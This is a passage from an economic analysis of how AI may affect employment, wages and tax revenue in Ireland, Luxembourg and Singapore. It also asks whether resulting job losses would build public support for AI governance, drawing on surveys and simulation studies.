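Ireland's export and GDP figures would be a poor guide to any damage from AI, which would show up more clearly in employment, wages and income tax.

### How much tax a few companies pay

Ireland's corporation tax revenue rose by 17% in 2025 to almost €33 billion, according to NewsIreland.EU's *Irish corporate tax income surges 17 percent* (2026). That was about 32% of all tax revenue, nearly as much as income tax. In recent years ten companies have paid more than half of corporation tax, according to the Irish tax authority, and most of the largest payers are American technology and pharmaceutical groups. If a company that paid €5 billion moved the ownership of its software to another country, Ireland could lose 15% of its corporation tax without any job losses.

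The technology sector provides just over 6% of Irish jobs but pays 17% of income tax and over 20% of corporation tax, according to Reuters' *Ireland highly exposed to AI-related U.S. equity price correction, finance ministry says* (2026). Together, those payments make up about 12% of all tax revenue, not counting the VAT that technology workers pay.

Corporation tax receipts are still rising and reached a record €10.8 billion in November 2026. The Irish Times' *Corporate tax surges to €10.8bn as new top-up rate feeds through* (2026) links this to strong technology earnings and a new top-up tax. The top-up raises the minimum rate for large multinationals from 12.5% to 15%, which brings in a fifth more tax from the same profit, so part of this year's growth is a one-time increase.

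Nobody publishes the share of Irish technology exports that stays in the country, so a rough estimate of the first-round loss has to start from wages and taxes. About 2.8 million people work in Ireland, so the sector has roughly 170,000 jobs. If they pay €90,000 on average, wages come to about €15 billion, and the sector's corporation tax adds nearly €7 billion. Losing a quarter of both would cost about €5.5 billion, or 1.7% of GNI*. That is similar to the estimates for the Philippines and Costa Rica, although those are shares of GDP. The Irish estimate leaves out local suppliers and assumes that tax falls in proportion to jobs.

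### Fewer young people in technology jobs

A 2024 government study, *AI: Friend or Foe?*, found that 63% of Irish jobs are relatively exposed to AI, compared with an average of 60% in advanced economies. *The emerging impact of AI on employment patterns in Ireland* (Hrynczuk, 2026) explains that the method uses Felten's index and the IMF's complementarity measure. Occupations count as highly exposed if they score above the median, so about half qualify by definition. The 63% figure means that Irish workers are somewhat concentrated in the more exposed half.

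Ireland's Department of Finance, where Hrynczuk works, has since looked for effects on employment. It grouped industries by how many of their jobs AI puts at risk and compared their growth. Technology and financial services were in the high-risk group. The February 2026 figures below come from The Sun Daily's *AI adoption already hitting Irish graduate jobs, finance department says* (2026), and the May figures come from Hrynczuk.

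| Employment growth | High risk | Medium risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ages, 2023 to 2025 (February) | about 4% | 4.5% | 6.25% |
| All ages, year to early 2024 to year to early 2026 (May) | 1.5% | 6.6% | 5.0% |
| Ages 15–29, same period (May) | −4.3% | 7.3% | 5.2% |

High-risk industries grew most slowly in both comparisons, and the gap widened. Young workers did well elsewhere, so a general shortage of jobs for young people does not explain the fall in the high-risk group. But medium-risk industries grew faster than low-risk ones in the May figures, which does not fit a simple relationship between exposure and job growth.

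The fall is steepest in technology, where employment among people aged 15–29 fell by 20% between 2023 and 2025 while employment among those aged 30–59 grew by 12%. In Hrynczuk's chart, which extends the series to early 2026 and sets the first quarter of 2023 at 100, the index is 62.5 for the younger group and about 108 for the older group. Total employment in the sector barely changed. If people under 30 held a fifth of the sector's 170,000 jobs in 2023, they have lost about 13,000, which is less than half a percent of all Irish employment.

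Some of that shift comes from workers ageing. If young technology workers were spread evenly between 22 and 29, an eighth of them would turn 30 each year and move into the older group. Three years without recruitment would then shrink the younger group by 37.5%, even with no layoffs. This figure matches the measured fall only by coincidence, since firms did hire some graduates and some young workers left. But the calculation shows that a hiring slowdown alone could produce most of the pattern, including some of the growth among older workers. The Department also concludes that adjustment has come mainly through hiring, because redundancies are costly and firms can pause recruitment easily (The Irish Times' *Ireland and younger workers ‘most exposed’ to AI impact on jobs* (2026)).

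### How much of the fall is due to AI

The employment figures are uncertain partly because they come from a household survey, and few of its respondents are under 30 and work in technology. If the survey reached 300 such people, chance could move the estimate by about 11% either way in any quarter. A fall of 37.5% is too large to be due to chance, but the difference between that figure and the earlier 20% might be. The index also compares two single quarters, whereas the growth rates in Hrynczuk's sector comparison average four quarters.

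The starting point matters more because, as in India, the pandemic hiring boom was ending just as language models arrived, so AI could hardly have caused the first part of the decline. The Department says a cyclical fall in graduate recruitment probably contributed along with AI, according to Gizmodo's *AI Is Starting to Show an Impact in Early-Career Jobs*.

The February figures give some support to the cyclical explanation. Employment among young people fell by 1% across all the high-risk industries but by 20% in technology. If technology employed a quarter of the young people in that group, youth employment in the other high-risk industries must have grown by about 5%. Banks do plenty of work that AI can do, so if exposure alone were driving the decline, the number of young people working there should have fallen too.

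AI could still explain the fall in young people's employment at technology firms, because those firms may have adopted it first. In 2024 just over half of large companies in Ireland used AI, compared with 12% of small ones, and the Department suspects that adoption is concentrated in the technology multinationals. By November 2025 more than 11% of Irish job adverts on the website Indeed mentioned AI, around three times the share in the EU or the United States. If AI is the cause, employment of young people in banks and accountancy firms should start to fall as those firms catch up. A fall confined to technology would suggest that the cause was the end of the pandemic boom.

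More recent evidence is mixed. Entry-level hiring has dropped by 16% in sectors where AI assists workers, according to *Entry-level hiring in AI-augmented sectors drops by 16%* (The Irish Times, 2026). But speakers at a conference in December said AI had hit older and younger workers about equally (*Public and private sector action required to deal with AI impact*, The Irish Times, 2026). One speaker came from Eurofound, an EU agency, so the claim may describe Europe more than Irish technology firms.

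Students seem to be turning away from computing in response to the hiring slump. The number who put a computing degree first on their university application fell from 4,067 in 2023 to 3,265 in 2026, although total applications rose by 14%. If the slump is temporary, Ireland could be short of computing graduates when it ends.

### Simulating a larger loss

Doorley, O’Connor and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and income inequality in Ireland*, estimated what a much larger loss of jobs would do to households and the government's budget. The study is a joint project of the Economic and Social Research Institute (ESRI), an independent Irish institute, and the Department of Finance. It works in five steps:

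1. **Set the size of the shock.** In the central scenario, AI eliminates 7% of jobs, wages rise by 2.6% for everyone still employed, and the annual return on savings and investments rises by 0.4 percentage points, from about 1.0% to 1.4%.
2. **Divide the job losses between occupations.** The researchers sorted workers into 39 groups and gave each an exposure score, adjusted for complementarity. Groups with higher scores lose a larger share of their jobs.
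3. **Choose who loses a job.** A computer picks workers at random within each group. The researchers repeated this 50 times and averaged the results.
4. **Divide the wage gains.** Workers in jobs that AI is more likely to assist get larger rises. Everyone with investment income gets the same increase in the rate of return.
5. **Apply taxes and benefits.** The ESRI's SWITCH model calculates each household's income under Ireland's 2025 rules. It treats the people who lost their jobs as unemployed for more than nine months, by which time their insurance-based benefit has run out.

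The second step uses this rule:

**share of a group's jobs lost = 7% × (group's exposure score ÷ average score)**

Technology professionals score 2.90 and the average is about 1.48, so they lose 13.7% of their jobs.

| Occupation group | Share of jobs lost |
|---|---|
| General and keyboard clerks | 18.0% |
| Customer services clerks | 14.6% |
| Technology professionals | 13.7% |
| Business and administration professionals | 11.4% |
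| Drivers | 3.9% |
| Health professionals | 0% |

The simulation shows zero job losses for health professionals because the researchers shifted the scale so that the lowest group scores 0, and a group that scores 0 cannot lose jobs. The random selection in the third step also does not account for age within a group, so the simulation probably understates losses among young workers, which are the main pattern in the employment data.

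Households with higher incomes lose more jobs. About 0.7% of people in the poorest tenth of the population become unemployed, compared with more than 5% in the richest tenths. Income before tax and benefits falls by the equivalent of 1% of disposable income in the poorest tenth and 6% in the second richest. The richest tenth loses slightly less because it owns most of the investments, and its investment income rises by almost 30%. Taxes and benefits offset nearly all of the loss for the poorest fifth and about half of it at the top.

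Inequality nevertheless rises in every scenario, by between 0.3 and 1.2 points on the Gini index, which runs from 0 to 100. Average income falls among well-paid households, but the gaps between them widen, because couples who both lose their jobs drop to the bottom of the income distribution while those who keep theirs get a pay rise.

The researchers estimated how combinations of job losses up to 10% and wage gains up to 5% would affect the public finances. Net revenue (income tax and social contributions minus welfare payments) falls by nearly a quarter in the worst case and rises by 14% in the best. The estimates exclude corporation tax and VAT, so the overall loss would be smaller if the companies that replace workers paid more corporation tax in Ireland.

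### Why the 7% is an upper bound

Doorley and colleagues say the central scenario could be considered an upper bound. The 7% comes from a 2023 US study by Briggs and Kodnani, who assumed that every job with at least half its tasks exposed to automation would disappear. Like Blinder's offshorability scores, that figure is an estimate of what is technically possible. Other estimates are far lower, such as Acemoglu's of around 1% of jobs. The simulation also assumes that nobody who loses a job finds another within the year.

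But the "upper bound" is only the highest of a range of published estimates, and the actual effect could be larger. Briggs and Kodnani wrote in March 2023, before AI agents could carry out long tasks, and their figure describes the American economy, where a smaller share of workers sell technology services to foreign clients. Like the IMF's model of Uruguay, the simulation also leaves out exports. If European customers bought less from Dublin, or a multinational closed its Irish office, those losses would add to the 7%.

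### If AI disappoints investors

Irish officials also worry about AI being less profitable than investors expect. In July 2026 the Department of Finance estimated the effects of a 10% fall in American share prices caused by a reassessment of AI. Compared with what would otherwise have happened, after one year:

- Modified domestic demand is 1.6% lower.
- Investment is 4.5% lower, exports 2.6% lower and household consumption 0.7% lower.
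- Employment growth is 0.7 percentage points weaker, equivalent to about 20,000 jobs.

A 20% fall in share prices roughly doubles the damage, to about 3.25% of modified domestic demand. The officials, quoted in The Currency, an Irish business publication, explain that a correction would reduce household wealth, make borrowing harder, lead multinationals to invest and hire less, and weaken demand for Irish exports.

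These are a model's estimates based on past relationships, and the near-doubling suggests that the modelled effect grows roughly in proportion to the fall in share prices, even in a crash. In a real crash, several large companies might cut their Irish offices in the same month, and the effect could be more than proportional. But companies pay corporation tax on profits, not share prices, so a company whose shares fell by 20% would pay Ireland the same amount if its profits held up.

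### Losing from both success and failure

Ireland is exposed to both risks because the same companies provide its best-paid jobs, its corporation tax and much of its investment. These companies may need fewer people in Dublin if their AI products succeed, and may cut staff to save money if the products fail to earn back their cost.

The effect on tax revenue depends on profits as well as payrolls. If AI let the technology sector cut its payroll by a quarter, the government would lose about 1.5% of its tax revenue, because income tax from the sector makes up about 6% of the total. The sector's corporation tax payments would have to rise by around 23% to make up for the loss, which is possible if the companies book the extra profit in Ireland. If profits and payrolls both fell by a quarter, the government would lose about 3% of its tax revenue, or €3 billion a year.

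AI may work well enough to replace workers and still disappoint investors in the companies that built it, because competition could push its price down towards what it costs to run. Customers would then keep most of the benefit.

| | Technology jobs in Ireland | Corporation tax | Data-centre investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces workers and earns large profits | Fall | Rises, if companies book the profits in Ireland | Rises |
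| AI disappoints and share prices fall | Fall | Falls | Falls |
| AI replaces workers but competition removes the profits | Fall | Falls | Probably falls |

Technology jobs fall in all three cases, but this is not inevitable, because AI could make Irish staff more productive and increase demand for what they sell. The growth among workers aged 30–59 may already be a sign of this.

### What could offset the losses

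Ireland may gain from AI in a way that Jamaica cannot, because some of the payments for AI go to companies in Dublin. OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there, and European customers contract with their Irish subsidiaries. When a French insurer replaces a foreign call centre with an AI agent, part of what it spends on the agent may therefore count as an Irish export. How much of this money Ireland keeps depends on how many people the subsidiaries employ and how much profit they declare there. A subsidiary that passes most of its revenue to its American parent adds little to the Irish economy beyond the wages it pays.

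Data centres have given the economy a larger boost so far. Robert Kelly, chief economist of the Central Bank of Ireland, says that exceptionally strong investment in AI and data centres is offsetting the effect of higher energy prices. The bank raised its forecast for domestic growth in 2026 to 3.3%. According to Ibec (2026), a business lobby, spending on computer equipment and software rose by 50% to nearly €6 billion in twelve months.

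The Department of Finance says that much of the equipment for data centres is probably imported and that the direct effect on employment will be limited (Irish Examiner's *Employment boost from data centres 'relatively limited'*). It also warns that the data-centre boom makes modified domestic demand harder to interpret, although officials adopted that measure to avoid the distortions in GDP. Data-centre investment offsets the risk to Ireland if AI succeeds, but it adds to the risk if AI fails, because it is among the first things companies would cut if AI disappointed investors.

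The government set up two funds in 2024 to save part of the corporation tax. The Future Ireland Fund receives 0.8% of GDP a year until 2035, to help pay for pensions and other costs from the 2040s. The Infrastructure, Climate and Nature Fund receives €2 billion a year until 2030, partly so that the state can keep building in a downturn. Together they take in roughly €6 billion a year, less than a fifth of the corporation tax collected in 2025.

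The rest supports ordinary spending. In the first eleven months of 2025 the government ran a surplus of €7.1 billion, excluding one-off back taxes from Apple, according to RTÉ (2025), the national broadcaster. If corporation tax had been about a fifth lower, that surplus would have disappeared. The saving rule also depends on GDP rather than the windfall, so a record month like November 2026 does not automatically increase the amount saved. The government cannot draw on the larger fund until the 2040s, so it would do little to help graduates who cannot find work now or to cover a deficit in the next few years.

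## Luxembourg and Singapore: exported finance

Much of Ireland's corporation tax depends more on where multinationals book their profits than on what their Irish staff do. Luxembourg and Singapore likewise earn money both by giving foreign clients a legal base and by selling them the work of accountants and compliance officers.

### What a finance centre sells

An investment fund pools money from many investors to buy shares or bonds. The fund is a legal entity, so its founders have to register it in a country, called its domicile. The people who choose the investments may work in New York or London. Others have to value the fund's holdings each day, record how much of the fund each investor owns, check new investors for signs of money laundering and prepare the accounts. Much of this work follows written rules, and AI can do a growing part of it.

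A fund's domicile provides courts that foreign investors trust, a regulator whose approval other countries accept, and a tax system that leaves most of the returns untaxed. Once Luxembourg's regulator has authorised a fund under the EU's main rules for retail funds, its managers can sell it in every member state. AI can draft the fund's prospectus, but the regulator must still authorise the fund, and a country does not gain a reputation by buying the software.

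Suppose a fund holds €2 billion and its domicile charges an annual tax of 0.05% of those assets. The fund also pays a local firm €2 million a year for administration, and €1.6 million of that goes to 16 employees. Income tax and social contributions take 35% of their wages. AI then takes over three quarters of the work:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Administrators employed | 16 | 4 |
| Their wages | €1.60 million | €0.40 million |
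| Tax and contributions on those wages | €0.56 million | €0.14 million |
| Tax on the fund's assets | €1.00 million | €1.00 million |
| Total of the two taxes | €1.56 million | €1.14 million |

Wages fall by 75% but tax revenue by only 27%, and the fund still counts as local in every statistic. If the administration firm keeps €1 million of the saving as profit and pays a quarter of that profit in tax, the state recovers about 60% of the revenue it lost on wages. If the fund's managers negotiate a lower fee instead, the saving goes to them or to their investors, most of whom live abroad.

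A fund's legal home and the labour that services it depend on each other to some extent. Regulators usually require a few qualified people in the country to oversee a fund, which protects some senior jobs. Managers also choose a domicile partly because experienced administrators and lawyers work there, so a centre that lost most of them might struggle to keep its funds if a rival offered lower taxes. AI could also help the rival by making it cheaper for managers to comply with an unfamiliar country's rules.

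### How much Luxembourg depends on finance

Finance produces about a quarter of Luxembourg's value added and a quarter of its tax revenue, including social contributions, according to the European Commission's *2026 Country Report*. A broader count in *The Role of the Financial Sector in the Economy*, a publication of the country's finance promotion agency, adds the law, audit and consulting firms that serve the sector. By that count, finance provided 30% of value added and 73,272 jobs in 2024, or 15% of all employees. It paid over €9 billion in wages, about €123,000 per job. The agency estimates that each finance job supports one more elsewhere in the country.

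Luxembourg's services exports are larger than its GDP because funds collect fees from foreign investors and pass much of the money on to managers abroad. The services trade surplus is a better guide to what the country earns. It was 33.8% of GDP in 2025, according to the IMF's *Luxembourg 2026 Article IV Consultation* (2026). Net payments of wages, interest and profits to people and companies abroad were 29.9% of GDP, so residents' income is about 70% of GDP.

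If nearly all of the financial sector's output serves foreigners, losing a quarter of that output would reduce Luxembourg's value added by up to 6%, almost three times the highest estimate for Costa Rica. A loss that large would require banks and funds to leave. If they stayed and AI removed a quarter of the sector's wages, the loss would be about €2.3 billion, or 2.6% of GDP, and some of those wages would become taxable profit.

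The legal side of the business can grow with little extra work. Finance was one of the main contributors to Luxembourg's growth in 2025 because interest rate cuts brought money into bond funds, and a fund that doubles in size needs hardly any more accounting. Over the longer run, though, the sector has added jobs while its output per hour has fallen. The European Commission suggests automation as one way to reverse that fall, and banks that automate might hire fewer people.

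Being a legal home has its own risks, most of them unrelated to AI. In 2024, 0.5% of businesses paid 75% of Luxembourg's corporate taxes, a concentration that resembles Ireland's. The government also has less room to absorb a shock than before, because its budget went from a surplus of 0.9% of GDP in 2024 to a deficit of 2.0% in 2025.

### Which workers in Luxembourg are exposed

Luxembourg came first in Murugan and colleagues' ranking, and its national statistics office, STATEC, estimates that 90% of its workers are exposed to AI. According to *Eléments de cadrage sur l'IA au Luxembourg* (Haas, 2026), 14% of workers are at risk of replacement and AI is likely to help 55%. The effect on the remaining exposed workers, about 21% of all workers, is uncertain. Those at risk mostly have secondary education and work in administration, sales or elementary jobs, while those AI is likely to help tend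 to be managers and professionals with a master's degree.

Haas lists four limits of such estimates:

- They leave out new kinds of jobs.
- They ignore likely economies of scale, especially in large companies.
- They describe what AI could do up to 2025, although it has improved very quickly since.
- They contain nothing about how fast firms will adopt it.

The second limit matters most for fund administration. An assistant that lets each accountant handle twice as many funds counts as "help" in the 55%, but a large administrator with a fixed number of funds would need half as many accountants.

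STATEC also looks for effects in employment data. From the start of 2023 to the third quarter of 2025, employment in technology and in law and accounting stayed within about 6% of its level in early 2024. Haas compares this with employment in the rest of the economy but does not decide whether the differences come from the business cycle, longer-term changes or AI. He also looks for effects on beginners by comparing the share of firms that use AI with the share of vacancies that require no experience. In technology, the share of vacancies requiring no experience never exceeded 14% between 2021 and 2025, so few of these jobs were open to beginners even before firms adopted language models. He also notes that companies have for years named a shortage of workers as the main limit on their output.

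### Workers who live across the border

Luxembourg had nearly 526,000 workers at the end of 2025, and about 43% of them commuted from neighbouring countries. If the 12 people who lose their jobs in the fund example match that average, about five of them live in France, Belgium or Germany. They spend most of their wages there, so shops in those countries lose sales. If finance lost a quarter of its wages and commuters bore 43% of that loss, the cost to Luxembourg's residents would be about 1.5% of GDP instead of 2.6%.

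The state is much less protected. Luxembourg generally taxes wages for work done on its territory, wherever the worker lives, so it would lose revenue from all 12 jobs. At the 35% rate used above, the tax on a quarter of finance wages would be almost €0.8 billion a year, or about 2% of government revenue.

However, commuters may not bear a proportional share of the losses. The IMF notes that Luxembourg nationals hold more automatable jobs than foreign residents or commuters, because more of them do administrative work. Many of those jobs are probably in government, which has no foreign clients. The IMF expects cross-border work to either soften a shock or spread it to neighbouring regions.

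Commuting could also increase any gains from AI. In the past, when productivity in Luxembourg rose faster than in its neighbours, wages rose too and drew in more foreign workers, so employment and GDP grew together. STATEC's long-term scenarios assume this would happen again. The IMF cites an estimate that AI could raise Luxembourg's productivity by around 2% over five years, nearly double the European average, partly because high wages make adoption more worthwhile. High wages also give employers a reason to replace workers, and a 2% gain is small compared with a 14% risk of replacement.

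### How many firms already use AI

Surveys of AI adoption often cover few firms, so Garbers, Gathmann and Gregory (2026), of the Luxembourg research institute LISER, used company websites instead. For *AI adoption by firms in Luxembourg and neighbouring countries*, they collected text from the websites of over 3 million firms in Belgium, France, Germany and Luxembourg between 2016 and 2024. A language model then classified each firm as using AI or not, based on its site. These classifications matched those of human readers 94% of the time.

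By 2024, 23% of Luxembourg firms used AI, compared with 16% in Germany, 10% in France and 8% in Belgium. Much of this lead comes from Luxembourg's mix of industries. Financial firms make up 31.5% of the Luxembourg firms in the data, but 5.9% of the firms across all four countries. In Luxembourg, 43% of financial firms use AI, which implies that about 14% of other firms do. If finance made up only 5.9% of Luxembourg's firms, the national rate would be about 15.5%. Garbers and colleagues make the same adjustment for every industry and get 14.3%, slightly below Germany's 14.8%.

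For Luxembourg, the 43% is more informative than the adjusted figure because the country exports finance. It suggests that local firms are adopting AI themselves instead of waiting for clients to do it. However, 47% of the AI uses mentioned on financial firms' websites were predictive tools, such as risk models, which do not handle an administrator's paperwork. Websites also show what firms choose to advertise, and a fund manager with five staff counts as much as a large bank.

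Finance workers' use of AI seems to be ahead of their employers' plans. ABBL's *AI in the financial sector* (2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 147 finance professionals. Eight in ten used AI at work, but two thirds had received no training in it and only 5% of their organisations had a formal AI strategy. A training provider working with the bankers' association ran the survey, and 41% of respondents worked in risk, compliance or audit, so it is weak evidence about the sector's accountants.

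### Singapore's exposure and its banks

Singapore's services exports equal roughly 70% of GDP, but shipping and business services account for much of that. Finance produces about 14% of GDP. If half of that output comes from foreign clients, losing a quarter of their business would cost Singapore about 1.8% of GDP, close to the estimates for Ireland and the Philippines.

*Impact of AI on Singapore's Labor Market* (Khan, 2024), an IMF paper, estimates that about 77% of Singapore's employed residents work in occupations that are highly exposed to AI, compared with 60% of workers in advanced economies. It uses the same method as the Irish study. Of all employed residents, 38.9% are in highly exposed jobs that AI is likely to complement, and 38.6% are in highly exposed jobs with low complementarity. The second group includes clerks, IT specialists, and business and administration professionals,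 the kinds of workers who staff a bank's back office. It includes 49% of employed women and 29% of employed men. The estimates use a 2022 survey of residents, so they exclude the many foreign workers on building sites and in factories, whose jobs are much less exposed.

The best-known job cuts are at DBS, Singapore's largest bank. In February 2025 its then chief executive, Piyush Gupta, said the bank expected to need about 4,000 fewer temporary and contract workers over three years because of AI. DBS planned to let their contracts run out as projects ended, without cutting permanent staff, and expected to create about 1,000 AI-related jobs. It had roughly 41,000 staff across all its markets, so not all the losses will be in Singapore. According to *Ask what AI can do for you* (Cheong, 2026), more than 70% of the bank's staff used AI by August 2026, and it was hiring for AI and data roles.

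Such cuts are gentler on permanent staff. They are also harder to see, because an expired contract probably does not count as a layoff in official figures. By contrast, the British bank Barclays plans to cut 5,000 jobs by the end of 2026, about 60% of them in support functions, according to The Business Times' *Barclays to cut 5,000 jobs in AI-fuelled push to lower costs* (2026).

### What Singapore's employment data show

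Finance and insurance provided 239,900 jobs in Singapore in March 2026, nearly 6% of employment, according to the Ministry of Manpower's *Labour Market Report First Quarter 2026* (2026). The sector gained 8,900 jobs over 2025 but lost 1,300 in the last quarter of that year and another 1,300 in the first quarter of 2026. All of the decline was in insurance, mainly because self-employed people left the business. Employment in the rest of finance did not change over the two quarters, so these data do not show AI reducing employment at banks.

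Singapore's later figures are weaker. *Retrenchments in Singapore inch up in Q3 2026* (Lim, 2026) reports that companies in all industries laid off 4,800 people in the third quarter of 2026, the most since late 2020, and that finance was among the sectors where layoffs remained high. Total employment still grew by 27,700. Openings for finance professionals had already fallen by June. Of the residents whom firms had laid off, 54.9% found work within six months, down from 60.7% a quarter earlier (Leow, 2026, *Laid-off locals take longer to find work in Q2 2026*).

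Firms mostly attribute layoffs to reorganisation, which may or may not involve AI. In a Ministry of Manpower survey, 56.4% of finance firms used AI, compared with 28.5% of all firms. Only 6.2% of firms reported that AI had reduced their headcount or hiring, and the ministry concludes that AI has changed jobs more than it has removed them. But if the 6.2% is a share of all firms, more than a fifth of the firms using AI have already cut jobs or hiring because of it.

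### Help for mid-career workers

In Ireland and India the slowdown mainly affected recruits, but layoffs in Singapore affect older workers more. In the first quarter of 2026, employers laid off 3.1 of every 1,000 resident employees in their fifties and 0.8 of every 1,000 under 30. Among those laid off six months earlier, 87% of people under 30 had found work, compared with 52% of people in their fifties.

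In Singapore, employers can use government schemes such as career conversion programmes and the Mid-Career Pathways Programme to retrain staff, and mid-career workers can take courses under the SkillsFuture Level-Up Programme. People who lose their jobs involuntarily can receive up to S$6,000 over six months while they look for work, according to the Ministry of Manpower (2026). The payment helps with bills but is far less than most bank salaries.

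In September 2026, 23 financial institutions that employ 40% of the sector's workforce promised to train all their local staff, more than 80,000 people, in AI skills by 2028 (Tan (2026), in *80,000 to get vital AI skills training*). Operations staff will learn to handle exceptions and check AI's output. This is sensible preparation for the work that remains, but it does not guarantee jobs. If AI reduces a team of ten processing clerks to three people who check its work, the other seven will need different jobs even if all ten are trained.

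### Compared with exporters of labour alone

Singapore has more than twice the share of highly exposed workers that Cucio and Hennig found in the Philippines, but a Philippine call centre has less to keep its clients once software can do the work. An American retailer that replaces its agents in Manila with software has no reason to keep paying anyone in the Philippines. A fund manager who replaces an administrator in Luxembourg still needs a domicile for the fund, and moving the fund elsewhere takes legal work and regulatory approval.

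The jobs themselves may be less safe in the finance centres. As with Uruguay's developers, high pay gives firms more reason to automate the work, and a Luxembourg finance worker's wages are more than five times the revenue a Philippine outsourcing worker brings in. Rules that make a named person responsible for checking a fund's accounts slow automation, but they don't require a large team to do the checking.

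Income from being a fund's legal home goes first to the government, lawyers and directors, so it does little for displaced administrators unless the state spends some of it on them. In the fund example, the government still collects €1.14 million a year and could use part of it to retrain the 12 people who lost their jobs. When a call centre closes, the government loses the wage tax that might have paid for retraining.

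## Whether economic shocks would build support for AI governance

A government whose country loses export jobs to AI has a reason to look abroad for help. It might turn to AI governance, the laws, standards and international agreements that shape how companies build and use AI, how governments tax it and who gains from it. The idea that job losses would build support for such rules depends on five steps:

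1. The losses are concentrated and visible.
2. People blame AI for them.
3. The people who are hurt organise.
4. They ask for rules on AI, not for subsidies or trade protection.
5. Their government has influence abroad.

An argument can look plausible at every step and still be unlikely as a whole. If each of the five steps had an independent 70% chance of holding, all five would hold about 17% of the time. The 70% is invented, and the steps are not really independent, because a loss that everyone can see is easier to blame on something and to organise around.

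### Four kinds of rules

If a Canadian telephone company replaced its call-centre workers in Kingston, Jamaica, with an AI agent, different kinds of AI governance would affect those workers very differently.

| Kind of governance | Example | What it could do for the Kingston workers | Who could adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rules for developers | Testing a model for dangerous abilities before release | Very little | Countries where AI companies are based or sell the most |
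| Labour rules | Notice and retraining before an employer brings in AI | Little, because the client made the decision | Jamaica, for employers there |
| Taxes and sharing of gains | A tax on AI agents | Money for retraining, if Jamaica receives any | Canada, because the agent's buyer is there |
| International agreements | A fund for countries that lose exports | Depends on the terms | Many governments together |

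Someone who loses a job to AI has a direct reason to want labour rules or a share of the gains, but only an indirect reason to want safety rules, because an AI agent that has passed every safety test can replace a call-centre worker as easily as an untested one. Clients may also trust the tested agent sooner.

The labour rules that would most help workers in exporting countries are those of the client's country, which will probably write them for its own workers. The American call-centre bill, for example, would give callers the right to speak to a human in the United States, which would not help call-centre workers in Manila.

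### How visible the losses are

Jamaica lost a third of the industry's jobs in about two years, but the effect on individuals is harder to see because unemployment hardly changed. In India and Ireland, the slowdown came mostly through reduced hiring. A graduate who is not hired gets no redundancy notice, has no former colleagues to organise with, and cannot know whether the job would have existed without AI.

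### Whom people blame

Most experiments on blame have studied Americans, and they suggest that people don't readily turn against technology. In three studies, the political scientist Baobao Zhang showed people evidence that automation threatened jobs much more than immigration or trade did, but their views on immigration and trade did not change (Axios, *Automation, immigration and fear*, 2019). *Restrict foreigners, not robots* (Wu, 2023) found that Americans like technology even when they worry about losing jobs to it. When the survey drew attention to that threat, they preferred to protect American workers with measures against outgroups.

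*Automation and Public Policy Preferences* (Ladreit, 2022) found that giving Americans a story about automation did not increase their support for government intervention. One reason may be that respondents did not think automation was especially unfair to workers and thought firms were justified in automating.

These three studies date from before or around the release of ChatGPT, but a more recent experiment had a similar result. Anil Menon and Zhang told people that transformative AI would arrive at dates ranging from 2026 to 2060. People who read the earlier dates became slightly more anxious about their jobs, but their support for measures such as retraining did not meaningfully change, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025).

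People connect AI with job losses when pollsters ask directly. In a 2026 Verasight poll of Americans, 78% expressed concern about job losses, the most consistent finding across groups. But people who worry about this in general may not blame AI for a particular layoff. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) notes that forecasts of which jobs are vulnerable differ widely, which may be why public opinion has not settled.

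American results may not apply to service-exporting countries, whose workers are the foreigners Americans blame for job losses. The closest available evidence is Jamaica's debate, in which industry leaders and the government have blamed almost everything except AI. Even when a client cuts staff because of AI, workers in Kingston may believe their jobs have simply moved to a cheaper country.

### Whether exposure raises support for regulation

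Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents compared pairs of imaginary regulations that differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether they were national or international. The researchers varied these features separately to measure how much each affected people's choices.

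People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. The gaps for the other two features were about a quarter as large. Support for regulating AI was strong in all seven countries, though lowest in India and South Africa.

Across seven countries, seeing AI as a high risk was significantly associated with support for regulation, but occupation was not. If support is spread evenly across occupations, it does not require losses concentrated in one of them. The finding has limited relevance here because broad occupational groups would not separate call-centre agents from other workers, and none of the seven countries is a small service exporter.

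Experiments that target people's own jobs find larger effects. Heinrich and Witko (2025), in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, showed people news about how technology would affect either routine or white-collar work. The news raised support for regulation only modestly on average, but people who knew more about technology responded strongly. Anelli and colleagues showed workers a video of a language model doing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. The video changed support for a tax on automation and for AI regulation, but not for traditional redistribution, as summarized by Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*.

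The video experiment is the best evidence for the argument because workers in service-exporting economies are likely to see roughly what the video showed. For example, a call-center agent in Manila might watch software answer the calls she used to take.

Two European studies found evidence against this. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that workers in more exposed occupations in Western Europe are less likely to support redistribution, the left or the populist right, and more likely to support the mainstream right. Its explanation is that these workers expect AI to raise their pay. In *Rage against the machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2025) studied 1,041 working-age British adults and found that people who used ChatGPT became more positive about AI and less likely to support government limits on it.

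The results are compatible if people respond to how they expect AI to affect them rather than to their exposure. An accountant who expects a pay rise and a call-centre agent who expects dismissal may have the same exposure score. Support for rules could therefore grow quickly once exposed workers start losing work, but none of these studies follows people who have already lost work to AI.

### From opinion to organised pressure

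Battiston and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. About two thirds of the control group expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and 64% wanted politicians to intervene. When the researchers offered three petitions on Change.org, 45% of the control group said they would sign one, but only about 3% of the whole sample did.

To test whether politicians could raise those numbers, the survey first showed some respondents an invented political statement about AI and automation. A pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points but did not make respondents more willing to sign a petition. The optimistic and balanced statements made respondents about 3 points less willing to sign. A politician who campaigned on AI might therefore change opinions without gaining activists, which helps explain why most parties have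 left the subject alone.

Parliaments are starting to discuss it. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, searched 1.5 million speeches from 33 parliaments, including those of India, Ireland and Singapore, for words related to AI and automation. A language model then classified the 19,411 speeches that the search found. Speeches about AI and work made up about 0.2% of the total in 2023 and 0.6% in early 2026. When speakers proposed a response, it was usually to invest in AI:

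| Response to AI's effect on work | Share of mentions |
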